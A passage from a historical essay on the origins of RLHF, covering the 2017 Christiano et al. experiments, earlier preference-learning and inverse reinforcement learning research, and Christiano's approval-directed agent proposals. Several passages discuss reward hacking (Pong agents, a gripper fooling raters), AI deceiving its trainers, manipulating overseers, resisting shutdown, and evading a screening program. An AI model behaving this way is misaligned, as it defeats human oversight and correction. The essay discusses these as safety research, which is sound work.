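Christiano and colleagues then removed one component at a time to see which ones mattered. In these tests, called ablations, the program supplied the comparisons, so they provide little evidence about how well each component works when people make errors.

The most important result came from an experiment that collected all the human feedback at the start of training. The reward model therefore learned only from the agent's early, unskilled behaviour. As the policy improved, it reached situations where the reward model's predictions were partly wrong, but it was still trained on them. In Pong, some of these agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long, repetitive rallies. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

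The earlier systems had also gone back to the expert repeatedly. The ablation clearly showed that without this practice, an agent with a powerful learning algorithm can learn the wrong behavior very well because its reward model is outdated.

The 2017 paper chose its questions by picking pairs on which the networks disagreed, but on some tasks picking pairs at random worked better. The effect of using several networks is harder to judge, because with only one there is no disagreement to measure, so the researchers had to switch to random questions as well. A year later, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, by Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, combined comparisons with expert demonstrations on nine games. Kaufmann and colleagues list that system as choosing its questions at random. Several researchers worked on both papers, so they apparently didn't think the more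 elaborate method was worth keeping in the second.

Clip length mattered much more. On the robot tasks, raters would have had to make significantly more comparisons to get the same results with single frames instead of clips. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per comparison but less per frame. Raters needed some time to understand even a very short clip, and beyond a certain length, the time they took to judge a clip grew in proportion to its length. The researchers tried to use the shortest clips in that proportional range and settled on one to two seconds.

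They also tested whether comparisons work better than scores by training the reward model on each clip's true total reward instead. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari, neither was consistently ahead. The main reason for using comparisons, though, was that people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them.

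### Debts to earlier work

The published version of "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (Christiano et al., 2017) says that its algorithm "follows the same basic approach as" Akrour's 2012 and 2014 papers, and that its way of asking for feedback "closely follows" Wilson's. It says its "key contribution is to scale" human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning.

Those statements don't show how much the earlier papers shaped the design. Kaufmann and colleagues note that in 2016 Christiano introduced semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which an agent gets feedback on only some of its experience. The feedback was then a numerical reward, not a comparison. But he was already thinking about how agents could learn from little feedback, so he may have reached the 2017 design partly independently of the earlier papers.

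The table compares the parts. "New" means new to learning from comparisons, since several of these parts already existed elsewhere in machine learning.

| Component | Earlier version | 2017 version | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall loop | Akrour and colleagues alternated demonstrations, rankings and practice | The same steps | Inherited |
| Choice formula | Already standard in 2014 | The same formula, with rewards summed over each clip | Inherited |
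| Short clips | Wilson and colleagues used pairs that began from the same situation | Pairs that usually begin from different situations | Adapted |
| Human error | Akrour and colleagues allowed errors only on fairly close calls | A flat 10% chance of a random answer | Adapted |
| Choice of questions | Estimates of disagreement or of the value of an answer | Disagreement among three networks | Adapted, and simpler |
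| Human judges | Simulated experts in most preference experiments; real trainers giving ratings in TAMER | Paid contractors making thousands of comparisons | Adapted |
| Reward model | A weighted sum of features | A deep network, reading the screen in Atari | New |
| Policy | Often a few hundred adjustable numbers or fewer | A deep network and modern reinforcement learning | New |
| Timing | Feedback and learning took turns | All three processes run at once | New |

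Some of the "adapted" entries mattered more than they might seem to. Wilson's method needed a simulator that could start from any chosen situation, and a supply of sensible situations to start from. In a complicated environment, the agent could never reach most randomly chosen situations. Christiano and colleagues needed neither because they cut clips out of whatever the agent happened to do. But a rater might see one agent in an easy spot and another in trouble. The researchers instructed raters to ignore how the agent had got there and judge only what happened in the clip.

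The "new" entries also need some qualification. Christiano and colleagues described their work as part of a trend of scaling up reward learning, and cited a 2016 system that applied deep networks to inverse reinforcement learning. Their reward model for the robot tasks had only two layers of 64 units, and they acknowledged that the true rewards in those tasks were simple formulas that an easier method could have learned. Most of the evidence for the claim that deep reward models were needed comes from the Atari experiments.

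The longer version of the 2017 paper makes earlier work look slightly more primitive than it was. It describes Akrour's 2012 and 2014 systems as relying on hand-coded features. That fits the 2014 experiment with a pole balanced on a cart, which used nine features of the pole's motion. But in the 2012 design the robot built its own features by grouping its sensor readings, and Akrour and colleagues stressed that this required no knowledge of the task. Their method still wouldn't have worked on a video game screen, so the mistake doesn't affect the 2017 paper's credit for scaling up the approach.

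### Few good questions or many cheap ones

The 2017 paper also reflected a change in how researchers thought about human time. The academics had treated the expert's time as scarce, and they became very good at asking few questions. In 2014, with a simulated user, Akrour and colleagues needed about two questions to balance the pole on the cart and 15 to keep a bicycle upright. In their 2012 paper, they wrote of needing only "a couple dozen bits" of information. By that standard, the 2017 paper's 700 comparisons for a robot task seems like a lot.

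Christiano and colleagues estimated that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group, using less than ten times as much human time. Each comparison was quicker because their contractors judged two-second clips, while Akrour's experts had to watch whole runs. But the 2017 agents had far more to learn, so the number of comparisons alone doesn't show which method was more efficient.

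According to the longer version of the paper, training an Atari agent took about a day on a rented machine and cost about $25. Five thousand comparisons took roughly five hours, which came to about $36 at the US minimum wage. Once human feedback costs about as much as computing, halving the number of questions no longer saves much. Christiano and colleagues concluded that further work on reducing the number of questions, a problem the field had spent six years on, was already reaching diminishing returns.

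The saving depended on judging only a tiny part of what the agent did. The paper gives the share as less than 1%, but the abstract on the conference website gives it as about 0.1%. The first figure is safer for the Atari runs, because a full run with 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips used 275,000 of 50 million steps, or a bit over 0.5%.

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), which presents a rival approach that learns from imperfect demonstrations, objects that the 2017 method needs thousands of labels and constant human supervision while the agent learns. The objection has some merit. Five hours of labour is cheap, but someone has to be available at the right times. The contractors signed up for time slots in a spreadsheet, and Christiano and colleagues thought the contractors' uneven pace might have hurt some of the Atari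 results.

### Does scaling count as invention?

There is a good case, based on the 2017 paper itself, that its contribution was engineering. The loop, the formula and the idea of short clips all came from earlier work. The reinforcement learning algorithms already existed, and their settings were nearly standard. The most elaborate component, the method for choosing questions, sometimes made results worse. The goal was also already public, because Akrour's group had named large-scale robot problems as a next step in 2012. On this view, the academics had the design and were waiting for better neural networks, which OpenAI and DeepMind had, along with the computers and the money to pay contractors.

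This argument wrongly takes success for granted. Before 2017 nobody knew how many comparisons a deep network would need. It has far more adjustable numbers than a weighted sum of features, so it might have needed millions. An agent might also have kept finding ways to score well with the reward model without playing the game, as the Pong agents did when the feedback stopped. The academics' results on small problems couldn't settle these questions. The academics also had reason for caution, because Akrour's group had failed to learn preferences directly from the numbers inside a neural network.

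Results from inverse reinforcement learning, a related method, support this. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* cites a 2018 test in which the best of these methods failed on Atari, even with near-perfect demonstrations and a lot of tuning. They also had years of academic work behind them, and the researchers who tested them had modern networks too. If scaling up only required a bigger network, they should have worked. The comparison is imperfect, because learning from demonstrations is a different problem and may be harder on Atari, but it shows that good results on small problems did not guarantee success on larger ones.

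Christiano and colleagues claimed to provide "the first evidence that these techniques can be economically scaled up" to the best reinforcement learning systems of the time. That claim could have turned out to be false, so finding that it was true was a discovery, even though it wasn't the invention of a method. Similarly, a chemist who shows that a known reaction works cheaply at industrial volume has learned something that the reaction's discoverer didn't know.

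The 2017 paper also contributed real design work. It ran the three processes at once, handled a reward that kept changing, and took clips from wherever the agent happened to be. These choices solved problems that barely arise with a small maze robot. None is a big idea alone, but together they are probably most of the reason the system worked, and a researcher with only Akrour's and Wilson's papers would have had to work them out. Other people could then follow the method. One programmer chose to reproduce the paper to improve his machine learning skills, and described the project in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*. He enjoyed it, but wrote that it wasn't what he had expected.

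The 2017 paper seems to have changed what researchers did next. When Wirth, Akrour and others surveyed preference-based reinforcement learning that year, most of the methods they covered learned a policy without a reward model. Kaufmann and colleagues report that reward models have since become dominant. The timing is consistent with the 2017 paper having influenced this shift but doesn't prove it, because better neural networks would have made reward models more attractive anyway.

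In 2017, Christiano and colleagues adapted a known design to work with deep networks and found that the human feedback cost about $36. "Invented RLHF" is too strong a description of this work, and "scaled up existing work" is accurate but can sound like an insult. They got the $36 result on tasks where a two-second clip usually shows whether things are going well. On Qbert the clips often didn't show this, and 5,500 human comparisons weren't enough to get the agent past the first level.

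## Inverse reinforcement learning and researchers in both camps

Well before 2017, academics and people worried about advanced AI had both suggested that a machine should learn its goal from people. Some researchers eventually belonged to both groups. If RLHF grew out of that shared idea, the question of which group invented it may have no good answer. The academic version of the idea is inverse reinforcement learning.

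### Working backwards from behaviour

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a widely used AI textbook, proposed inverse reinforcement learning in a three-page paper, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998). Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for the behaviour that earns the most of it, whereas Russell wanted to start from the behaviour and find the reward. Arora and Doshi (2018), who surveyed the resulting field, link the proposal to an interest in modelling how humans and animals behave. This fits the papers Russell cited, which include studies of when horses switch from a trot to a gallop, how bees forage and how birds learn songs.

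*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) supplied the first methods and mentioned two uses: finding out what a natural system is optimising, and teaching a machine a skill from an expert's example. A machine could also learn a skill by copying the expert's actions, but a robot that has copied someone's route to the kitchen gets stuck when somebody moves the table. If it has learned that the person wants to reach the kitchen, it can find another way.

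The trouble is that many rewards explain the same behaviour. Take a house with two rooms, a kitchen and a study. Every minute a woman can choose either room, and she always chooses the kitchen. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the field from an online AI magazine, gives the general condition that Ng and Russell proved a reward must meet if the observed behaviour is to be the best possible. In this house it comes down to one line:

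R(kitchen) ≥ R(study)

Here R is the reward for spending a minute in a room. Very different rewards pass this test:

| Kitchen | Study | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | She slightly prefers the kitchen |
| 0 | −50 | She hates the study |
| 0 | 0 | She doesn't care where she is |

The differences matter when something changes. Suppose building work makes the kitchen noisy, which takes 10 off its reward. If she only slightly prefers the kitchen, she should move, because the kitchen is now worth −9 and the study 0. If she hates the study, she should put up with the noise, because the kitchen's −10 is still better than the study's −50. A robot helper that had watched her for a year could not tell which to suggest.

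Ng and Russell dealt with this by choosing the reward that makes the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin, while keeping rewards small. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, this rule gives the kitchen 1 and the study −1. The rule is a sensible way to pick an answer, but the robot learns nothing new about the woman from it.

In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir kept all the candidate rewards and gave each one a probability. Their method also allows for mistakes by assuming that people choose an action with a probability proportional to exp(value), with a setting for how reliable they are. Apart from that setting, a choice between two actions follows the same Bradley-Terry formula that the 2017 paper used for pairs of clips. The two fields therefore applied much the same statistical model of human choice to different data.

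### Learning a skill without learning the goal

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the ambiguity. They assumed the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights. Their main example was driving, where a good driver trades off several things but would find it hard to say exactly how.

Say there are two features, and an expert spends 80% of the time in the right-hand lane and 5% too close to another car. The expert's average reward is

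w₁ × 0.80 + w₂ × 0.05

If a learner also spends 80% of the time in that lane and 5% too close, it gets the same average reward as the expert whatever w₁ and w₂ are. So the learner can match the expert without knowing the weights. The algorithm chooses weights that give the expert a higher average reward than every policy found so far, uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, and repeats until the learner's averages are close to the expert's.

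Abbeel and Ng showed that their method gets close to the expert's performance in a small number of rounds, even though it may never recover the expert's reward. That's a very good result for teaching a car to drive, but it's much less useful for finding out what people value.

The approach worked outside simulators. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Brian Christian on the alignment problem*, Christian, a writer, describes a Stanford helicopter that learned stunts from a human pilot's attempts. Even when the pilot couldn't quite do a stunt, the system could work out the intended stunt and perform it better.

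### Hibbard's proposal and Yudkowsky's objection

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin who was worried about superintelligent machines, proposed building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. More powerful machines would then get their reward from what the simple ones had learned. In outline this is closer to RLHF than inverse reinforcement learning is, because one system learns a model of human reactions and a second trains against it.

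Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded one of the first organisations devoted to AI risk, thought it would end in disaster. He imagined a program trained on examples in which smiling people are labelled positive and everything else, such as a frowning woman, a cat or a mountain, is labelled negative. Even a million such examples wouldn't determine how to classify a smiley face the size of a molecule if none of them included one. A sufficiently powerful machine might then turn all the matter it could reach into tiny smiles.

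Hibbard replied that by the time anyone could build such a machine, it would recognise human expressions better than a person could and wouldn't mistake pictures of smileys for them. His reply doesn't address the possibility that a machine could understand that people didn't mean tiny smiles and still pursue them if doing so earned it more reward. Yudkowsky later made a related point about a "reward button" that people press when a machine behaves well. The button might work while the machine is weaker than its trainers, but a machine that could outwit them would have a reason to deceive them.

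Both problems appeared in mild form in the 2017 experiments, when Pong agents played endless rallies and a robot put its gripper in front of the camera. Asking for more comparisons during training fixed the first problem, but it can't fix the second if people make the same mistake every time.

In his best-known early contribution to the idea of training a machine on human approval, Yudkowsky argued that it wouldn't work, which complicates the safety-origin account.

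### Uncertain goals and inconsistent people

Daniel Dewey's "Learning What to Value" (2011) was more constructive. Dewey argued that a very capable reinforcement learner would pursue its reward for its own sake and so end up working against people. He proposed an agent that is uncertain about its goal and judges each action by averaging over the possibilities:

value of an action = sum over outcomes of [P(outcome) × sum over goals of P(goal given outcome) × score of that outcome under that goal]

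Dewey's agent assigns probabilities to its possible goals and updates them using evidence. Dewey left open what should count as evidence. Demonstrations or comparisons could, but the paper has no experiments with either.

Ramachandran and Amir assigned probabilities to possible rewards in 2007, for ordinary academic reasons, and Akrour's group averaged over possible rewards in a similar way in 2012. Similar mathematics appeared in several places within about five years, possibly because averaging is the obvious approach when you don't know what someone wants. The resemblance is poor evidence that one group borrowed from another.

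Owain Evans worked on how to infer people's preferences from their behavior when they often act against their own wishes. In "Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents" (2016), Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman considered someone who sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. An algorithm that assumes people act sensibly would infer that this person prefers doughnuts. Their algorithm also allowed for the possibility that the person is prone to temptation or has false beliefs, for example about which restaurants are open, so it could infer that the person would rather have eaten at the café.

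Evans was at Oxford and his co-authors were at Stanford, and the paper appeared at a mainstream AI conference. The work also had a safety motive. In a later forum post, Evans and a co-author wrote that inverse reinforcement learning interested them because it might be used to learn human values for AI safety, and they named Russell as the main person to propose this.

### Russell's turn to AI risk

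Russell had thought about losing control of AI since at least 1994, when he was finishing his textbook. But in the interview *Defining Intelligence* (2017), he says he didn't yet understand exactly why people would fail to keep control, and describes his younger self as "a pretty straightforward techno-optimist".

According to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), Russell decided in 2014 that the purpose of AI should be the overall quality of human experience, but he didn't see how a machine could know what that was. A few months later, at a meeting in the German foreign ministry, he discussed inverse reinforcement learning with Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher known for his warnings about superintelligence. "That was where the two things came together," Russell said. By June 2015 he was lecturing on the subject. Krakovna's *Stuart Russell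 on the long-term future of AI* (2015) lists getting machines' values to match people's among the research problems he discussed.

If Russell's date is right, inverse reinforcement learning existed for 16 years before he, its inventor, saw it as an answer to AI risk. The account is his own, and stories of sudden insight tend to get neater with retelling, but it's hard to see why he would date the connection later than it happened.

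### A game in which the human teaches

The academic and safety lines of research came together in print in 2016. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cited Bostrom's book on superintelligence alongside the inverse reinforcement learning papers of 2000 and 2004. Russell was one of the four authors, and Pieter Abbeel, who had worked on the driving research, was another. The acknowledgements list both the US military's research agency and the Future of Life Institute.

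They saw two faults in the standard approach to inverse reinforcement learning. First, a robot that watches people in the morning might learn to want coffee for itself, when it should learn that people want coffee. Making the human's reward the robot's permanent objective easily fixes this. The second fault is harder to fix. The approach assumes that people do a task as efficiently as they can, but someone who is teaching slows down, explains and shows where the spare coffee is.

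Their solution was a game for two players, a human and a robot:

1. At the start, the human knows what she wants. The robot knows only how likely each possibility is.
2. At each step both see the situation, both act, and each sees what the other did.
3. Both get the same reward, which depends on what the human wants.

Because the human and the robot share a reward, both gain when the human teaches and the robot learns, so nobody has to program teaching or learning as a separate goal.

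In one of their examples, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. θ is between 0 and 1, and the robot considers every value equally likely. The human goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples. An expert in the usual sense would make two staples, because that is worth the most on her turn. The robot would learn only that θ is below 0.5. Its best guess would then be the average of that range, 0.25, and it would make 90 staples. If she makes one of each instead, a robot that expects expert behaviour concludes that she values both equally:

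| She makes | Worth to her | Robot makes | Worth to her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains about 4 overall. In this game she should make one of each whenever θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554, while a conventional expert would do so only at exactly 0.5.

This example proves the paper's main result, that a human can sometimes do better by not acting like an expert when the robot assumes it is watching one. Designers should therefore expect experienced users to break the assumption that standard inverse reinforcement learning depends on. The paper also shows that the best pair of strategies is exponentially easier to compute than in general cooperative games with private information. Even so, *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative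 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) still described solving these games as intractable before offering a faster method.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a robot learned to navigate a grid from a demonstration. Across 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, demonstrations designed to teach worked better than expert ones on all three measures. The robot did best when it expected the human to be somewhat unreliable. If it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing, and if it expected perfection, too many preferences were consistent with the same route. But a program played the human, and computing the best strategies assumes that someone can program both players, which the researchers called "clearly infeasible in reality".

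A related game from Russell's group shows why this was also safety research. In Quanta Magazine's version, a robot must decide whether to book a hotel room for a woman called Harriet. It thinks the room is worth between −40 and +60 to her, so booking it is worth +10 on average, while doing nothing is worth 0. The robot can also ask Harriet first and let her switch it off. If every value in the range is equally likely, there is a 60% chance that she wants the room, and in those cases it's worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The robot therefore does better by letting her decide, but it would gain nothing by asking if it were certain of her wishes.

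### Is "safety or academia" a false choice?

All this supports an argument that the dispute over RLHF's origin rests on a mistake. Set out in full, it goes like this:

1. Before 2017, both academics and people worried about advanced AI proposed that machines should learn their goals from people.
2. Some researchers belonged to both groups.
3. If the same people and papers belong to both groups, it makes no sense to credit one group instead of the other.
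4. RLHF came out of this shared work.
5. So asking whether AI safety or academia produced RLHF is a false choice.

Both premises are true, and Russell and Evans are not the only examples of the second. Christiano earned his doctorate at Berkeley, where Russell teaches, though in theoretical computer science, and the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had authors from both universities and companies. But it's hard to find much overlap before 2014, and by then Akrour's and Wilson's groups had already published the papers that the 2017 algorithm follows.

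The argument fails at its third premise. Some people have degrees in both medicine and law, but the two are still separate professions. The relevant evidence is how the rest of each group behaved, and Russell is a good witness because he knew both groups. In the 2017 interview, published four months before the 2017 paper, he asked why his colleagues weren't considering how to keep control of AI. He said their arguments for ignoring the question seemed to come from "a defensive reaction". He was especially annoyed by a report from a panel of distinguished scientists that, as he read it, basically denied that human-level AI was possible. He said "they should all just resign" if that was the official position of the AI community.

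The announcement of Russell's lecture for CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies threats to human survival, similarly said that some in mainstream AI dismissed the concerns and that the field needed "a fundamental reorientation". *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, which came after his 2019 book, still described uncertainty about a machine's objective as relatively unstudied in AI.

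He had some reason to exaggerate, since people who want a field to change usually describe it as badly in need of change. By 2007, Ramachandran and Amir had already studied a machine's uncertainty about rewards, though they didn't apply it to control. Russell's ideas were also gaining acceptance by 2020, when the deep learning researcher Yoshua Bengio told Quanta Magazine that they were "making their way into the minds of the AI community". But this suggests that the ideas were not yet widely shared there in 2011.

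A weaker version of the argument still holds, which is that a researcher's employer or department is a poor guide to their motive. A Berkeley professor may be working on AI risk, and a safety researcher may be using a standard academic method. Despite this overlap, it is fairly clear who had the method first.

### Demonstrations and comparisons

The fourth premise depends on treating two methods as one. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from demonstrations, while RLHF as the 2017 paper practised it learns a goal from comparisons. Popular accounts often merge them. A Santa Fe Institute summary of a column by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell puts backflips learned from human feedback under "Inverse Reinforcement Learning", and The Gradient treats learning from behaviour that people can recognise but not demonstrate as an extension of inverse reinforcement learning. This usage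 is understandable, since both methods learn a reward from people, but it hides whether a person has to demonstrate behaviour or compare examples of it.

To teach the simulated robot a backflip through inverse reinforcement learning, someone would have had to move its joints through a good one, which almost nobody could do. For RLHF, a person only had to say which of two attempts looked more like a backflip. Kaufmann and colleagues also note that a learner struggles to outperform the person demonstrating a task, and that people often don't demonstrate what they want from a machine. For example, a driver who tailgates may still want a self-driving car to keep its distance.

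Comparisons also help with the ambiguity that Ng and Russell found, because the machine can choose what to ask. In the two-room house, watching the woman while the house was quiet could show only that the kitchen was worth at least as much to her as the study. A machine could instead ask her to compare the noisy kitchen with the quiet study. If she picks the kitchen, it must be worth at least 10 more to her than the study, which rules out two of the three rewards in the table.

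The two methods can be combined, as Ibarz and colleagues did in 2018. Quanta Magazine also describes a University of Texas system that learns from ranked demonstrations and can outperform the people who gave them. But the 2017 paper came before these hybrids, and it followed the Akrour and Wilson papers, which used comparisons.

The 2016 cooperative game is general enough to describe RLHF, with each comparison as a move by which the human tells the robot about her preferences. That doesn't show that RLHF came from the game, though. Christiano told Quanta Magazine that Russell's team had clarified the problem and helped to "spec out what the desired behavior is like", which is different from supplying the method.

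## What the authors said they were trying to do

The 2017 algorithm followed academic papers, but the people who adapted it could have had their own reasons. The best evidence of those reasons is what they wrote before RLHF was famous. Their later interviews are weaker evidence, because by then they had an incentive to claim credit or avoid blame.

Christiano kept an unusually full record of his aims. It starts in December 2014, two and a half years before the 2017 paper, with a proposal for an AI agent that has no goal of its own.

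### Approval-directed agents

At the time, most people who worried about advanced AI assumed that a powerful system would pursue some goal, and asked how to give it the right one. Christiano suggested an alternative, which he called an approval-directed agent. In his description a person called Hugh oversees an agent called Arthur, and Arthur chooses each action in two steps:

1. Estimate how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he thought about it at length.
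2. Take the action with the highest expected rating.

The ratings have to reflect how much is at stake. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and expects Hugh to know for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour only 0.01, so Arthur drives. Suppose Hugh instead gives a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.995 and a fatal crossing 0. Then

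expected rating of crossing = 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

and Arthur takes the detour. In a later post Christiano wrote that he found it much easier to compare two actions than to rate one. A bare choice between two actions leaves out how much better one is, but he thought that was acceptable for most purposes.

He had several reasons for preferring approval to goals. Someone who sets a goal for a very powerful agent has to judge whole futures, while Hugh only has to judge the next action. An agent with a slightly wrong goal also has a reason to hide the mistake and resist correction. But if Hugh gets careless with his ratings, Arthur does careless work and somebody notices.

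About a year later, in *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano added the case of an agent that has orders to switch off but believes it could serve people better by staying on. An approval-directed agent switches off if its user would approve of that. He also argued that the overseer's job is easier than it looks, because the overseer needs to know everything the agent knows but nothing more. For example, if one of two boxes contains a diamond, the overseer can train an agent to choose well by judging which box is more likely to have it, given what the agent knows, without finding out which one does.

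The most obvious objection is that Arthur's decisions can't be better than Hugh's judgement. In chess, Arthur would play moves that look good to Hugh, even if they lose. Christiano's answer was to improve Hugh along with Arthur, by starting with a weak agent and using agents like it to help Hugh judge slightly stronger ones. He spent much of his later research trying to make this work.

Christiano had less of an answer to manipulation. An agent that searches hard enough for a highly rated action might find one whose description alone distorts Hugh's judgement. He pointed out that the agent gains from this only when a person looks at the proposal, but he agreed that the danger remained and reported that some safety researchers considered it a deal-breaker.

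Yudkowsky objected that a machine trained to predict people's approval might learn a rule that is nearly right but leads it to do something terrible, such as killing its users. Christiano thought even a vague understanding of people was enough to predict that they don't approve of being killed. Another commenter, Ryan Carey, replied that this is true of the kinds of actions people normally take, but that a system searching for the highest predicted rating will tend to find odd cases where the prediction fails. Carey seems to have been right about the general problem, since the Pong agents that learned to rally forever in 2017 were a harmless example of it.

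The 2017 method kept the idea of training on human approval but left out part of what was supposed to make this proposal safe. In the proposal, Arthur considers only the rating of his next action and leaves it to Hugh to think about where that action leads. TAMER worked much the same way in 2008, for reasons unrelated to dangerous AI. The 2017 agents instead maximised their total predicted reward over time, so they could plan ahead to collect approval, which is a goal in the ordinary sense. In this respect, TAMER, which academics had built years earlier, was closer to Christiano's safety proposal than the method that made him famous.

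### Making human judgement affordable

Nobody can rate every action an agent takes. In *Concrete approval-directed agents*, Christiano proposed checking about one in a hundred:

1. One learner proposes an action. In 99% of cases the system simply takes it.
2. In the other 1%, a second learner decides whether to challenge the proposal.
3. If it does, a person scores both the proposal and the challenge, with help from more agents of the same kind.
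4. The first learner trains on those scores. Because it learns only from checked cases, it chooses every action as if somebody were going to score it.

Christiano stressed that a programmer could write this code straight away, which was unusual for a plan meant to work on very advanced AI. He also expected it to perform badly in most areas. For the plan to work in the long run, agents would have to explain their choices almost as well as they made them, people with AI assistants would have to be able to judge the explanations, and the agents would have to be unable to corrupt the judging. He had already dropped one safeguard, a less intelligent program that screened what the learners told the person, because the learners might find a way to communicate with the program. He wrote that this might be "a bad omen of surprises to come".

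The most important of these posts for the history of RLHF is *Efficient feedback*. It uses the example of a program that answers questions in ordinary language. The usual way to train one was to collect human answers for it to imitate. Christiano thought this was a mistake, because it counts a good answer as a failure if it doesn't resemble the human one. A program trained this way wouldn't learn to use clumsy but clear wording when that was the best it could do, or to admit that it didn't know something a person would know.

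He preferred to have people score the answers the program actually gave. But its answers change as it learns, so people would have to keep scoring them, which gets expensive. He proposed training an evaluator to predict the human ratings and using it to train the program, with both processes running in parallel. He wasn't sure whether the evaluator should give scores or compare answers. Comparisons would still work as the answers improved, while people would have to keep adjusting a scale of scores.

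The post outlined RLHF for a question-answering program years before ChatGPT. Christiano gave two reasons for the work, both related to what he then called AI control, roughly what people now call alignment. He thought safer designs tended to need more human involvement, so making that involvement cheaper would help them compete with less safe ones. He also said the cost of human feedback was already hindering safety experiments. In *Reward engineering* he repeated the proposal in a sentence and said the general approach seemed useful throughout AI, but especially for control. The posts appeared on *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, which he described as speculations on designing "safe, efficient AI systems".

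*Efficient feedback* compares Christiano's plan with two standard areas of machine learning. Semi-supervised learning combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones, and active learning chooses which examples to ask about. The paper doesn't mention preference-based reinforcement learning, even though Akrour's group had already published a system with the same loop. Christiano may have known of this work and left it out, but it seems more likely that he reached the idea by himself and found Akrour's papers later, before 2017. In that case he wouldn't have been the first to have the idea, but the safety-origin account would still be right about why he wanted the method. He called the idea "very straightforward" and expected the difficulty to lie in making it work.

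### The oversight problem in 2016

In June 2016 the subject moved from a blog to a widely read research paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei, Christiano and four others. One of the problems it listed was "scalable oversight", which means supervising an AI system well when people have limited time and attention for it.

The first approach the paper considered was semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which an agent sees its reward only some of the time. Amodei and his co-authors suggested starting with a very simple experiment, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and added that a person could provide the rewards directly if the agent needed few enough of them. A year later, in 2017, Amodei and Christiano published experiments in which people did provide the feedback, though they gave comparisons instead of rewards and the tasks were much harder than balancing a pole.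 Two of the 2017 authors had already described the problem and roughly how to study it, which makes it difficult to argue that OpenAI added the safety purpose afterwards for publicity.

But they also wrote that a good method of this kind would probably be useful for reinforcement learning "independent of its relevance to safety". They considered other approaches too, such as having a person give an agent rough information about its decisions as a whole, or using hierarchical reinforcement learning, an existing technique in which a high-level part of the system sets tasks for lower-level parts. They suspected that ordinary progress on that technique might solve some of the oversight problem by itself.

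### An announcement and a paper

The 2017 paper and OpenAI's announcement of it describe the same work with different emphases. OpenAI opened the announcement with safety, warning that even a slightly wrong goal can lead to dangerous behaviour. It ended by inviting people who wanted to work on such problems to join its safety team, and said it and DeepMind planned more joint work on long-term AI safety.

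Christiano and colleagues began the paper by saying they hoped to extend the reach of reinforcement learning. They raised misalignment in the next paragraph, citing Bostrom, Russell and *Concrete Problems*. They then listed four requirements for a solution: it should handle tasks that people can recognise but not demonstrate, let non-experts teach the agent, scale to large problems and use little human feedback. Neither these requirements nor the abstract mentions danger.

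A sceptic could conclude that safety was the publicly stated aim and capability the real one. One could also argue that the researchers cared about safety but played it down for conference reviewers, many of whom found the subject odd. Neither document can settle this, because each suits its audience. OpenAI was recruiting, and the paper had to pass peer review.

Two of the authors posted more informative comments online when the paper appeared. A reader complained that the system still depended on many hand-tuned settings that nobody really understood. Christiano replied that this mattered little if the aim was to turn AI that works into AI that works and does what people want. Amodei agreed that simpler systems would be desirable, including for safety, but explained that the team had deliberately added human feedback to an ordinary learning system with as few changes as possible. The team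 also hid the game score from its agents, which it would have had no obvious reason to do if it only wanted them to play better.

The two aims were also less separate than the sceptic assumes, because on Christiano's view a safety method that nobody would use commercially has failed. In *Concrete approval-directed agents*, he wrote that if developers can automate a task at some cost, the safe method should be able to do the same task for not much more. He explained his reasoning in a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours. People who build AI are competing with one another, so if safe systems work less well, many of them will choose unsafe ones. To prevent this, either everyone has to agree to hold back or somebody has to make safe systems competitive.

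But if making AI more useful is part of making it safe, a lab can describe nearly any profitable improvement as safety research, and its employees may sincerely believe it. The theory therefore needs other evidence, such as work on problems that offered no early profit. The 2017 authors did some of that work, and five of the six co-wrote research programmes explicitly about safety. Amodei and Christiano co-wrote *Concrete Problems* in 2016, and Leike, Martic and Shane Legg co-wrote a long safety agenda in 2018.

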